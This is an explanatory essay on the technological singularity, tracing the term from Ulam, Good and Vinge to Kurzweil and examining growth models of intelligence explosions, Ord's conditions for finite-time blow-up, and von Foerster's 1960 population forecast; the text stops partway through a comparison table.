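# The technological singularity as a date, an event or a being, and how it would change society

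## Where the idea comes from and what people mean by it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than any human, or ever faster technical progress, would make it impossible for life to continue as people now know it. In most recent versions the cause is artificial intelligence (AI), though some writers expect enhanced human brains to have the same effect. The word has no settled meaning. Some people use it for a date they predict from a growth curve, others for an event, such as the start of runaway self-improvement in machines, and a few for a superhuman being. These claims are separate, since a superhuman mind could appear after decades of ordinary growth, or fail to appear even if growth follows the curve to its predicted date.

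A few terms come up in almost every version. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A *superintelligence* far surpasses people in all or nearly all of that work, though writers differ on how far. Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers, set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Such a multiple is hard to interpret, because an IQ score only ranks a person against other people, so multiplying it by a thousand has no meaning.

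*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, with or without people involved. If this cycle ran fast enough, the result would be an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that advances that would have taken years take months or less.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. For example, if t is the time in years and T is a fixed date, the quantity 1/(T − t) equals 0.1 ten years before T, 1 a year before, and about 365 a day before. At T it is undefined. Applied to technology, the comparison suggests runaway growth with a fixed end date, because T is set in the equation from the start.

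In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg lists progress that becomes infinite in finite time as one meaning of the term, but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He complains that the word's mathematical sound has led people to assume that the whole idea needs a literal infinity, and so to dismiss it as unphysical.

In physics, a black hole has a singularity at its centre, where the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, give infinite density and infinite curvature of space-time. Most physicists take these infinities as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The event horizon is a boundary around the centre that nothing can cross outwards, including light, so nobody outside can see what happens within. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a collection of essays on the technological singularity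 with replies from critics, Eden, Moor and colleagues judge that the term owes more to black holes than to mathematics.

Writers often confuse two comparisons with a black hole, one with its centre and one with its horizon. The centre stands for a point where a familiar measure stops being meaningful, as IQ might for a mind far above the human range. The horizon stands for a limit on foresight, which depends on where the observer is. According to general relativity, a traveller who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that people who lived through a singularity would notice a sudden change at a particular moment, even if nobody beforehand could have predicted what came after it.

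### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. Eden and colleagues trace it to the British writer Samuel Butler, who argued in the novel *Erewhon* (1872) that machines would evolve into life-forms far superior to people, and to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed a formula for the acceleration of technical change, using coal consumption to measure progress. Five years later he drew history as a curve that climbs towards a vertical line.

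The use of "singularity" for this idea goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to design the first modern computers and died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it as a long memoir for the American Mathematical Society. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) recalls a conversation about how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their known form. The memoir covers the idea only in that one sentence, which appears among remarks on von Neumann's tastes and humour. The sentence does not make clear which of the two men chose the word, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

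The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

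Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. He later recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His 900-word piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* is the earliest use that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records under *Singularity*. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. He likened the transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", though a limit on what people can understand is more like the black hole's horizon. He wrote that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible.

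Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its standard form in a talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes both Ulam and Good and explains how Vinge's idea differs from von Neumann's. As Vinge reads Ulam's 1958 sentence, von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. A century of dizzying change with only human minds at work might therefore fit Ulam's sentence, but Vinge would not count it as a singularity.

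The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which describes the singularity as a "rupture in the fabric of human history" and predicts it for about 2045, a date that *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps. Kurzweil returns part of the way to von Neumann's emphasis. He includes superhuman intelligence but bases his argument mainly on long-term trends of accelerating technology.

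### A date, an event or a being

Marc Stiegler treats the singularity as a date in a story that the magazine *Analog* printed in 1989. He writes that "Singularity is a time in the future", when change comes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Eden and colleagues describe it as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization". The idea of the singularity as a being is clearest in fiction. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), a character speaking of AI that can improve itself promises that "the day will come when we control the Singularity", much as people learned to control fire. The character treats the Singularity as something that exists and acts, and that people might tame.

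Outside novels, writers rarely call a being itself "the singularity". The science-fiction writer David Brin came close in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 exchange, when he described some people's hope that humanity will "combine into a single macro-entity" with almost godlike knowledge. More often, writers define the singularity by the arrival of superhuman beings.

Vinge's 1993 essay treats the singularity as a date, an event and a being. Vinge based the date largely on the remarkably steady improvement in computer hardware, writing that "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". The event is an intellectual runaway that probably surprises the researchers involved and ends the human era within perhaps a month or two. Its cause is the creation of beings with greater than human intelligence, whether by AI or by one of three other routes, and the last part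 of the essay discusses what they would be like. Vinge moves between these senses without saying so, which does no harm as long as all three come true together.

In a 1998 exchange, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims in Vinge's idea of the singularity: a near-vertical rise in the rate of progress, superintelligence, and unpredictability. If the first two happened but people could foresee much of what came next, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another. He also thought it unfortunate that some writers had made unpredictability part of the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking about the period after the singularity at all.

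### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he had helped to found, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted arguments about the singularity into three schools of thought. He gave each school a fairly modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. | Technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive, AI included. |
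| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before. | Only a mind at least as intelligent could know what a superhuman mind would do, so nobody can predict anything after its creation. |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. Once technology can produce smarter minds, those minds can produce smarter ones again. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

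Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil in the accelerating change school, Vinge in the event horizon school, and Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school. The strong claim of the intelligence explosion school follows the logic of nuclear fission, so it matters a great deal whether each improvement leads, on average, to more or less than one further improvement. With an average of 0.9, the chain would die out after about ten improvements, including the first, while with an average of 1.1 it would keep growing.

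The three core claims are compatible and support one another. If technological progress speeds up, it will sooner produce brains or machines that are better than the human brain. Those brains or machines then do the work of invention, which completes the feedback loop of the intelligence explosion. A world in which the inventors are no longer human would differ in kind from the present one.

The strong claims contradict one another, as Yudkowsky shows with a forecast for 2099. Suppose somebody extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the end of the century. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out any prediction of a world that superhuman minds run. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because human engineers working at human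 speed produced the old doubling time, and minds that ran at the speed of transistors would not take as long.

Yudkowsky gives no example of a conflict between the remaining pair, the horizon and the explosion, and their conflict is milder. Someone who says that the process will run quickly to superintelligence is predicting what happens after the first smarter-than-human mind, and a strict believer in the horizon has to object. But that prediction is about how capable the new minds become, while the argument for the horizon is strongest when applied to what they would choose to do.

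Yudkowsky is less convincing when he assigns Vinge to a single school. He says that Vinge coined the word and that the event horizon is its original meaning, but Ulam's sentence, which is about acceleration, is 25 years older than Vinge's piece in *Omni*. Vinge also quoted Good's intelligence explosion with approval, in an essay that calls both superhumanity and the intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity. The schools therefore work much better for classifying arguments than for classifying authors.

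### How far the definitions vary

Sandberg's 2010 survey found nine meanings in use. Five concern the shape of a curve: accelerating change; technology that speeds up its own development; growing complexity that ends in a crisis; the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve; and infinite progress. Two describe an upheaval, either an intelligence explosion or a shift to a new form of organisation, as when machines or posthumans succeed humanity. (A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose capacities go far beyond any present human's.) Sandberg lists the emergence of superintelligence separately. The remaining meaning, the prediction horizon, concerns what people can know.

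Some of these meanings are close to opposites. At the inflexion point of an S-curve, progress is at its fastest and about to slow down, while under infinite progress it never slows. Yudkowsky had refused to count the inflexion point as a school because he considered it a bare definition without an argument. Even people who choose the same item from Sandberg's list may disagree about whether the change would happen to one small group or to the whole economy, and whether it would happen on the timescale of computers or of historical eras.

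Three years later Eden and colleagues looked for what different accounts of the hypothesis had in common. They had asked economists, computer scientists, philosophers and others to define it precisely, and the answers differed on whether it concerned an event or a period, machines or posthumans, a unique occurrence or one of several. All of them included acceleration in some quantity and a discontinuity in human history, and the editors took these two elements as jointly necessary and sufficient. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) added a third, superintelligence, which he said the earlier definition had taken for granted.

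The formula is useful, but it excludes cases that other people count. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, a + bt, where a is its starting level and b its yearly gain. When machines pass the human level, the change looks sudden because people hardly notice differences among machines far below that level. This scenario ends in superintelligence and could well end the human era, but Eden's first condition excludes it because the growth doesn't accelerate. The physicist Eric Chaisson, by contrast, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but denies that this step would matter more on a cosmic scale than earlier ones did.

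Much of the variety in definitions comes from what people choose as the "some quantity" in Eden and colleagues' definition. Kurzweil uses computations per second per dollar, while other authors use economic output or the flow of energy. Thorstad, who builds on Eden and colleagues' definition, uses the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. Philosophers now usually target that version, and evidence about economic growth bears on it only indirectly.

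One proposed way to settle what counts as a singularity is to define it by a number. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. A strong singularity would pass every lower threshold, so defining the term this way avoids disputes over where to draw the line. But by Sandberg's count, almost nobody expects a singularity of this kind.

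Eden worried more that people confuse two scenarios for superintelligence. In the first, software becomes superintelligent, which he called one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the second, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and they leave disease and ageing behind. He complained that journalists who use one word for both have made the debate look sillier than it is.

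Some researchers have stopped using the word. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that go under the name. AISafety.info, a website that explains the dangers of AI to newcomers, reports that the word is no longer used much by researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Meanwhile, heads of AI companies have taken it up. In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the world was now in the singularity, and that the transition was part of one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point. These claims conflict if the singularity is an event. The statement makes more sense if Altman means a period on the curve, in which case it depends on the curve's shape.

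## Which kinds of growth reach infinity at a definite time

An exponential curve, of the kind Altman described, has no special date on it. For a curve to run to infinity at a definite time, growth has to speed up as it goes, and by enough. The simplest equation that shows how much is enough is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant k sets the general pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the current level of A affects that speed.

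The effect of p is easiest to see in the doubling times. Each doubling adds twice as much as the one before, and growth is 2^p times as fast, so it takes 2/2^p times as long.

If p = 1, that ratio is 1 and every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. With k = 0.1 a year, A doubles about every 6.9 years. If you redrew the graph each year with the current level set to 1, you would get the same curve every time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 1/2, for example, it takes about 1.4 times as long, and A eventually grows with the square of time.

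If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. With p = 2, a starting level of 1 and k = 0.1 a year, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and the whole infinite series takes 10 years. The curve is A = 10/(10 − t), so A reaches 2 after 5 years, 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 years and infinity at year 10. An exponential curve that starts at the same level and speed reaches only 2.7 by year 10 and takes 46 years to reach 100.

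For any p above 1 and any starting level A₀, the date is

t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

The formula comes from tracking 1/A^(p−1) instead of A. This starts at 1/A₀^(p−1) and falls at the steady rate (p − 1)k, so it reaches zero at a definite time, when A becomes infinite. In the example, 1/A starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year.

Any exponent above 1 gives a definite date, which gets later as the exponent approaches 1 and disappears only at 1 itself. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, set both k and the starting level to 1 and found the date at t = 1 for an exponent of 2, at t = 10 for 1.1 and at t = 100 for 1.01. Very late dates mean little in practice. With an exponent of 1.01, A has already multiplied by about 10^30 at t = 50, halfway to the date, and a real process would probably have run out of room to grow long before then.

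Growth that reaches infinity at a finite time in the model is called *singular growth*. When p is above 1, the curves are hyperbolas or close relatives, and people often call them all hyperbolic.

### How a research loop gets an exponent above 1

The American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and assumed that the speed of this improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting artificial members as well as human ones. Once the machines match the human community in capacity, the halving time drops from four years to two. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more artificial researchers, who bring the cost down faster still.

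If c is the size of the community, with the human part as 1, Solomonoff's two assumptions combine into dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. The constant a is 0.1733, which gives the four-year halving time when c stays at 1. R is yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 buys as much capacity in a year as the whole human community has, at the initial price. When c is large, the c² term dominates, so the loop behaves like the equation with p = 2. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold delays the date by only about 17 years.

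Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, reached a similar result from different assumptions. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of computers. Each added unit of knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. If people do all the research at a steady pace, W rises linearly and V grows exponentially, as Moore's law describes. If computers do all the research, W rises at a rate proportional to V, and V follows a hyperbola to infinity. This is again the case p = 2, because V grows at a rate proportional to V².

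Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, since much new knowledge replaces old knowledge instead of adding to its effect. He tried weaker links and was surprised by how weak they could be and still produce a singularity. One still occurs if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow only in proportion to knowledge, so that V = W². Growth became exponential, with no singularity, only when he weakened the link to V = W.

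Economists start from a gloomier assumption, that ideas get harder to find as research goes on. Their standard equation, which goes back to Charles Jones in 1995, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ covers duplication. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β. That is below 1, so technology cannot keep up even exponential growth.

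Full automation changes the result by making L depend on A. Suppose that A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and that AI does research as well as people do. A fixed stock of computing power C then runs a number of artificial researchers equal to C times A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, in other words whenever r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r is the *returns to research effort*: it compares what extra research labour brings in with the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

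Papers on the subject use the letter r for both quantities. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the exponent p in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for λ/β. One quantity exceeds 1 exactly when the other does, so confusing them does not change whether a model has a singularity, but it can change the date considerably. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.5 but p is only 1.25. In general, p − 1 = β(r − 1), where r is λ/β.

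It is easy to miss the confusion between r and p in the values that Chan and colleagues use as an illustration, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, because β is so close to 1 that r and p are both about 1.39. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the whole infinite series takes 19 months, but they warn that this is not a forecast. A λ of 1.40 is odd on the usual reading of the equation, which caps λ at 1, because it would mean that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way.

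The step from L to CA is more doubtful than the algebra that follows it, because it counts researchers and so treats enough weak ones as equal to one strong one. Ord remarks that a model of this kind describes a labour explosion, and that the intelligence explosion still has to be modelled. Tadepalli (2026) makes the same objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the paper's example, the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

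Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. Each has its own returns to research effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and in this model A reaches infinity under the same condition. If efficiency improves quickly but the share of tasks rises too slowly, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If the share rises quickly but efficiency lags, a fixed stock of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

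### Faster than exponential, with no date

Faster-than-exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a definite date often occur together in the economic literature, which has blurred the two ideas. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use "explosive" for growth that is faster than exponential. This causes no error when the speed of growth is A raised to a power p, because every p above 1 gives both faster-than-exponential growth and a date at which A becomes infinite. Ord's first result is that this depends on the speed being a power of A.

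If A grows at a speed given by any positive function f(A), a small rise from level A takes a time equal to the size of the rise divided by f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time needed, which is the integral of 1/f(A). The curve has a singularity if this total is finite, a requirement Ord calls the *blow-up condition*. Otherwise, the curve never reaches infinity, however steep it becomes.

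If A grows at the rate A log A, it stays finite at every date. The growth is faster than exponential, since the percentage growth rate, log A, keeps rising. Each doubling also takes less time than the last, but the times shrink only roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, but it eventually passes any number, so the doublings never run up against a final date. The resulting curve is a *double exponential*, an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential. If A starts at 2 and t counts years, A is 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10^16 after four.

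Squaring the logarithm makes growth reach infinity at a definite time again, as Moravec found in 2003. The doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, a series with a finite sum. The table arranges some of the cases Ord lists by how their doubling times change.

| Speed of growth dA/dt | Successive doublings | Growth of A | Infinite at a definite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Each takes twice as long as the last | Straight line | No |
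| √A | Each takes 1.4 times as long | Square of time | No |
| A | All take the same time | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | Double exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | Shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | Singular, but not a hyperbola | Yes |
| A² | Each takes half as long | Hyperbola | Yes |
| e^A | Shrink faster than by any fixed ratio | Singular, and slow until just before the date | Yes |

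Kurzweil preferred A log A. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, he argued that the value of a network to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, so the total value for n users grows as n log n. He found it hard to justify a power above 1, and hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The curve on which he dates the singularity therefore doesn't reach infinity at any definite time.

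An earlier model of Kurzweil's got double exponential growth by assuming instead that the resources for computation grow exponentially regardless of how much people know. Sandberg objects that knowledge presumably helps to pay for those resources, and that any such feedback would bring back the singularity. He is right if the feedback is proportional to a power of knowledge. If it is only logarithmic, knowledge (A) again grows at a rate proportional to A log A, which doesn't reach infinity at a finite time.

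Ord suggests that A log A might describe AI research because the number of artificial researchers could contribute a factor of A, and weak spillovers between them a factor of log A. But he admits that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this type, and that some extra duplication or difficulty could easily push growth out of it. He writes that the possibility of such intermediate growth would be little more than an interesting footnote on this evidence alone, but his second result makes it much more important.

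### Why the length of each round matters

In the equations so far, any gain in A raises the speed of growth at once. An AI system, however, has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback from a microphone placed too close to its speaker. At a distance of 30 metres, the sound builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are too short for most people to notice, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. But the steps in AI research can take months or years.

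Ord uses the term *generation time* for the time one round takes. To show its effect, he retells Solomonoff's argument with rounder numbers. In this version, AI does all the work of keeping Moore's law going, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers and halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years, so computers are infinitely fast at the end of that time.

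Now suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip. The first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it now takes a month, as does every later round. At the end of year 4, six rounds are complete and computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast. From the sixth round on, this is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of one month, so speed keeps rising but no longer reaches infinity at a definite time.

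Larger gains per round would not restore the singularity. Growth at a rate of A² gives a singularity when feedback is instantaneous. If each round instead adds A² to A, a start of 1 leads to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. These values grow as a double exponential, but each is finite, and if each round takes at least a month, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite stretch of time. For A to pass every finite level by a fixed date, infinitely many rounds would have to finish before that date.

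This leads to what Ord calls the Singularity Theorem. When growth happens in rounds, A reaches infinity at a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to cover infinitely many ever shorter stretches.
- The gains in A add up to more than any finite amount.

Both conditions must hold for there to be a singularity. The first is that the generation times add up to a finite total, which they may not do even if they shrink towards zero. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total has no limit, and there is no singularity. The second condition is much easier to meet, because the gains can stay constant or even shrink, as long as their sum is unlimited.

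Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a time unit and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two time units, yet this process has no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. A rises by only about 2 in the first four rounds, but this process reaches a singularity roughly 100 time units after the start. Whether growth has a singularity is therefore a very poor guide to how fast people would see things change, at least until close to the singularity.

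The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time. If each round takes a month and multiplies A by an ever larger factor, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. A forecaster who looked only at the doubling time would wrongly expect a singularity, because A is still finite after any finite number of months.

Li and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different model, in which new software adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay above zero removes the singularity. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, so A grows double exponentially. The proof depends on where the delay enters the equation, and Li and colleagues caution that it does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous channel of feedback.

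In Ord's examples of feedback loops in AI, a round of improvement can take decades (designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips), months (finding a better way of training models) or seconds (rewriting the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools). The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how far either method can go.

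Ord concludes that a feedback loop that works in rounds normally produces faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. This is hard to dispute in the long run, since nobody has described a way to design and test AI systems in no time. It is less informative about the next few years, because growth can closely follow a curve that reaches infinity at a definite time while rounds are still getting shorter by a steady percentage. Growth leaves that curve only when the rounds stop getting shorter.

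### What A measures

In most of these models A is "capability" or "software quality". Even if intelligence can be measured, someone has to choose a scale, and whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends partly on that choice. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially.

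A singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm. In Moravec's 1999 model, for example, computer speed V follows a hyperbola and knowledge W is the logarithm of V. W rises slowly until the very end, but both become infinite at the same moment. The singularity is the one feature of the curve that survives taking the logarithm, although hardly anyone expects growth to actually reach infinity.

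A singularity can disappear when the scale of measurement changes. Suppose that A is the average number of tasks a system completes before it makes a mistake. A system that is right 99% of the time scores 100, one that is right 99.9% of the time scores 1,000, and one that never makes a mistake scores infinity. Reaching infinity on this scale would be a real event but not a paradoxical one, because the same system scores 100 on the percentage scale. Ord borrows a distinction from physics between singularities that depend on the choice of coordinates and those that don't. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, which physicists later recognised came from the coordinates he had used, while the singularity at the centre remained in any coordinates.

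One of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the *time horizon*, has this weakness. The research organisation METR estimates it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system could do tasks like those in METR's collection at any length. Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job, and that another system might do harder tasks with far less computing power. He adds that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might still fail in fields where there is no automatic way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

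### Infinity as the point where the model fails

Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models believes A will reach infinity. Solomonoff did not. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point. He also acknowledged that his own equations relied on the cost of computing continuing to fall, which had happened only because radically new technologies kept arriving, and nobody could guarantee the next one. He predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years before the date at which his equations reach infinity. Chan and colleagues also treat the infinity in their equation as a sign that the equation stops being valid. Because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited, r must eventually fall below 1.

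The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg describes, took the infinity as a reason to reject the equation. They required that knowledge never become infinite at a finite date in the future and never have been zero at a finite date in the past. The first requirement excludes p above 1 and the second excludes p below 1, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a simple model of a complicated process does not have to hold for all time. Physicists still use general relativity despite its infinities.

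A model that is wrong about infinity can still predict a large rise and its timing almost exactly. Suppose that the example with p = 2 describes some technology perfectly until A has risen a thousandfold, to 1,000, and that a physical limit then stops all further growth. That happens in year 9.99, less than four days before the predicted infinity.

An intelligence explosion could hit a ceiling at many different levels. Ord lists the limits of reasoning itself (even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems), the energy and matter within reach, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and gaps in the training data. Growth might also stall earlier because of a flaw in the system that started it. If growth can stop at any of these points, two explosions need not end at the same level, and people who write about them need to argue for what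 they often assume, that the process ends with something close to omniscience.

Ord thinks a limit on how short the generation time can get would probably take effect before a limit on intelligence. In the history he sketches, progress is exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but much steeper, and it levels off as the systems approach a ceiling. Nothing in this history becomes infinite. He adds that a loop that only ran the old curve at ten times the speed would still produce a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers.

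No finite record of growth can confirm a singularity or rule one out unless the forecaster has already assumed the form of the equation, because the blow-up condition depends on the whole curve, including the part that has not happened yet. Suppose that some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the power-law equation, this acceleration would point to a singularity. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite.

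## The singularity as a date

Some growth curves, such as hyperbolas, reach infinity at a finite date, so fitting one to historical data gives a date for the singularity. Exponential and double exponential curves have no such date, so a forecaster who uses one has to choose a level that would count as the singularity and calculate when the curve will reach it. In 1960 the Austrian American physicist Heinz von Foerster got a date from a hyperbola fitted to world population. Ray Kurzweil gets his from the growth of computing power and a threshold. Both dates depend on growth continuing as before.

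### Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population down, because its members compete for food and space. The paper's hypothesis was that people are an exception. They can communicate and so form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is playing a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays it better. The growth rate per head should therefore rise with the number of people. The paper made it proportional to a power of the population and let the data determine the power. The result was

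N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the growth equation, p is about 2.01. Each doubling takes about half the time that is left, and N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026. The typical distance between the estimates and the curve was about 7%.

The exact day, 13 November, was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The margin of error in von Foerster's paper was 5.5 years either way, from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

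Von Foerster and his co-authors also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The older estimates therefore lie on much the same curve as the newer ones, which is some evidence that the curve describes the past, but much weaker evidence about the future. Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so it clearly fails at some point in the past.

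The table compares the formula with the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), both for 1 January of each year. The last United Nations figure is a projection.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Formula divided by real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 2.99 | 0.93 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.41 | 0.90 |
| 1994 | 5.64 | 5.63 | 1.00 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 1.12 |
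| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.98 | 1.56 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 3.4 |
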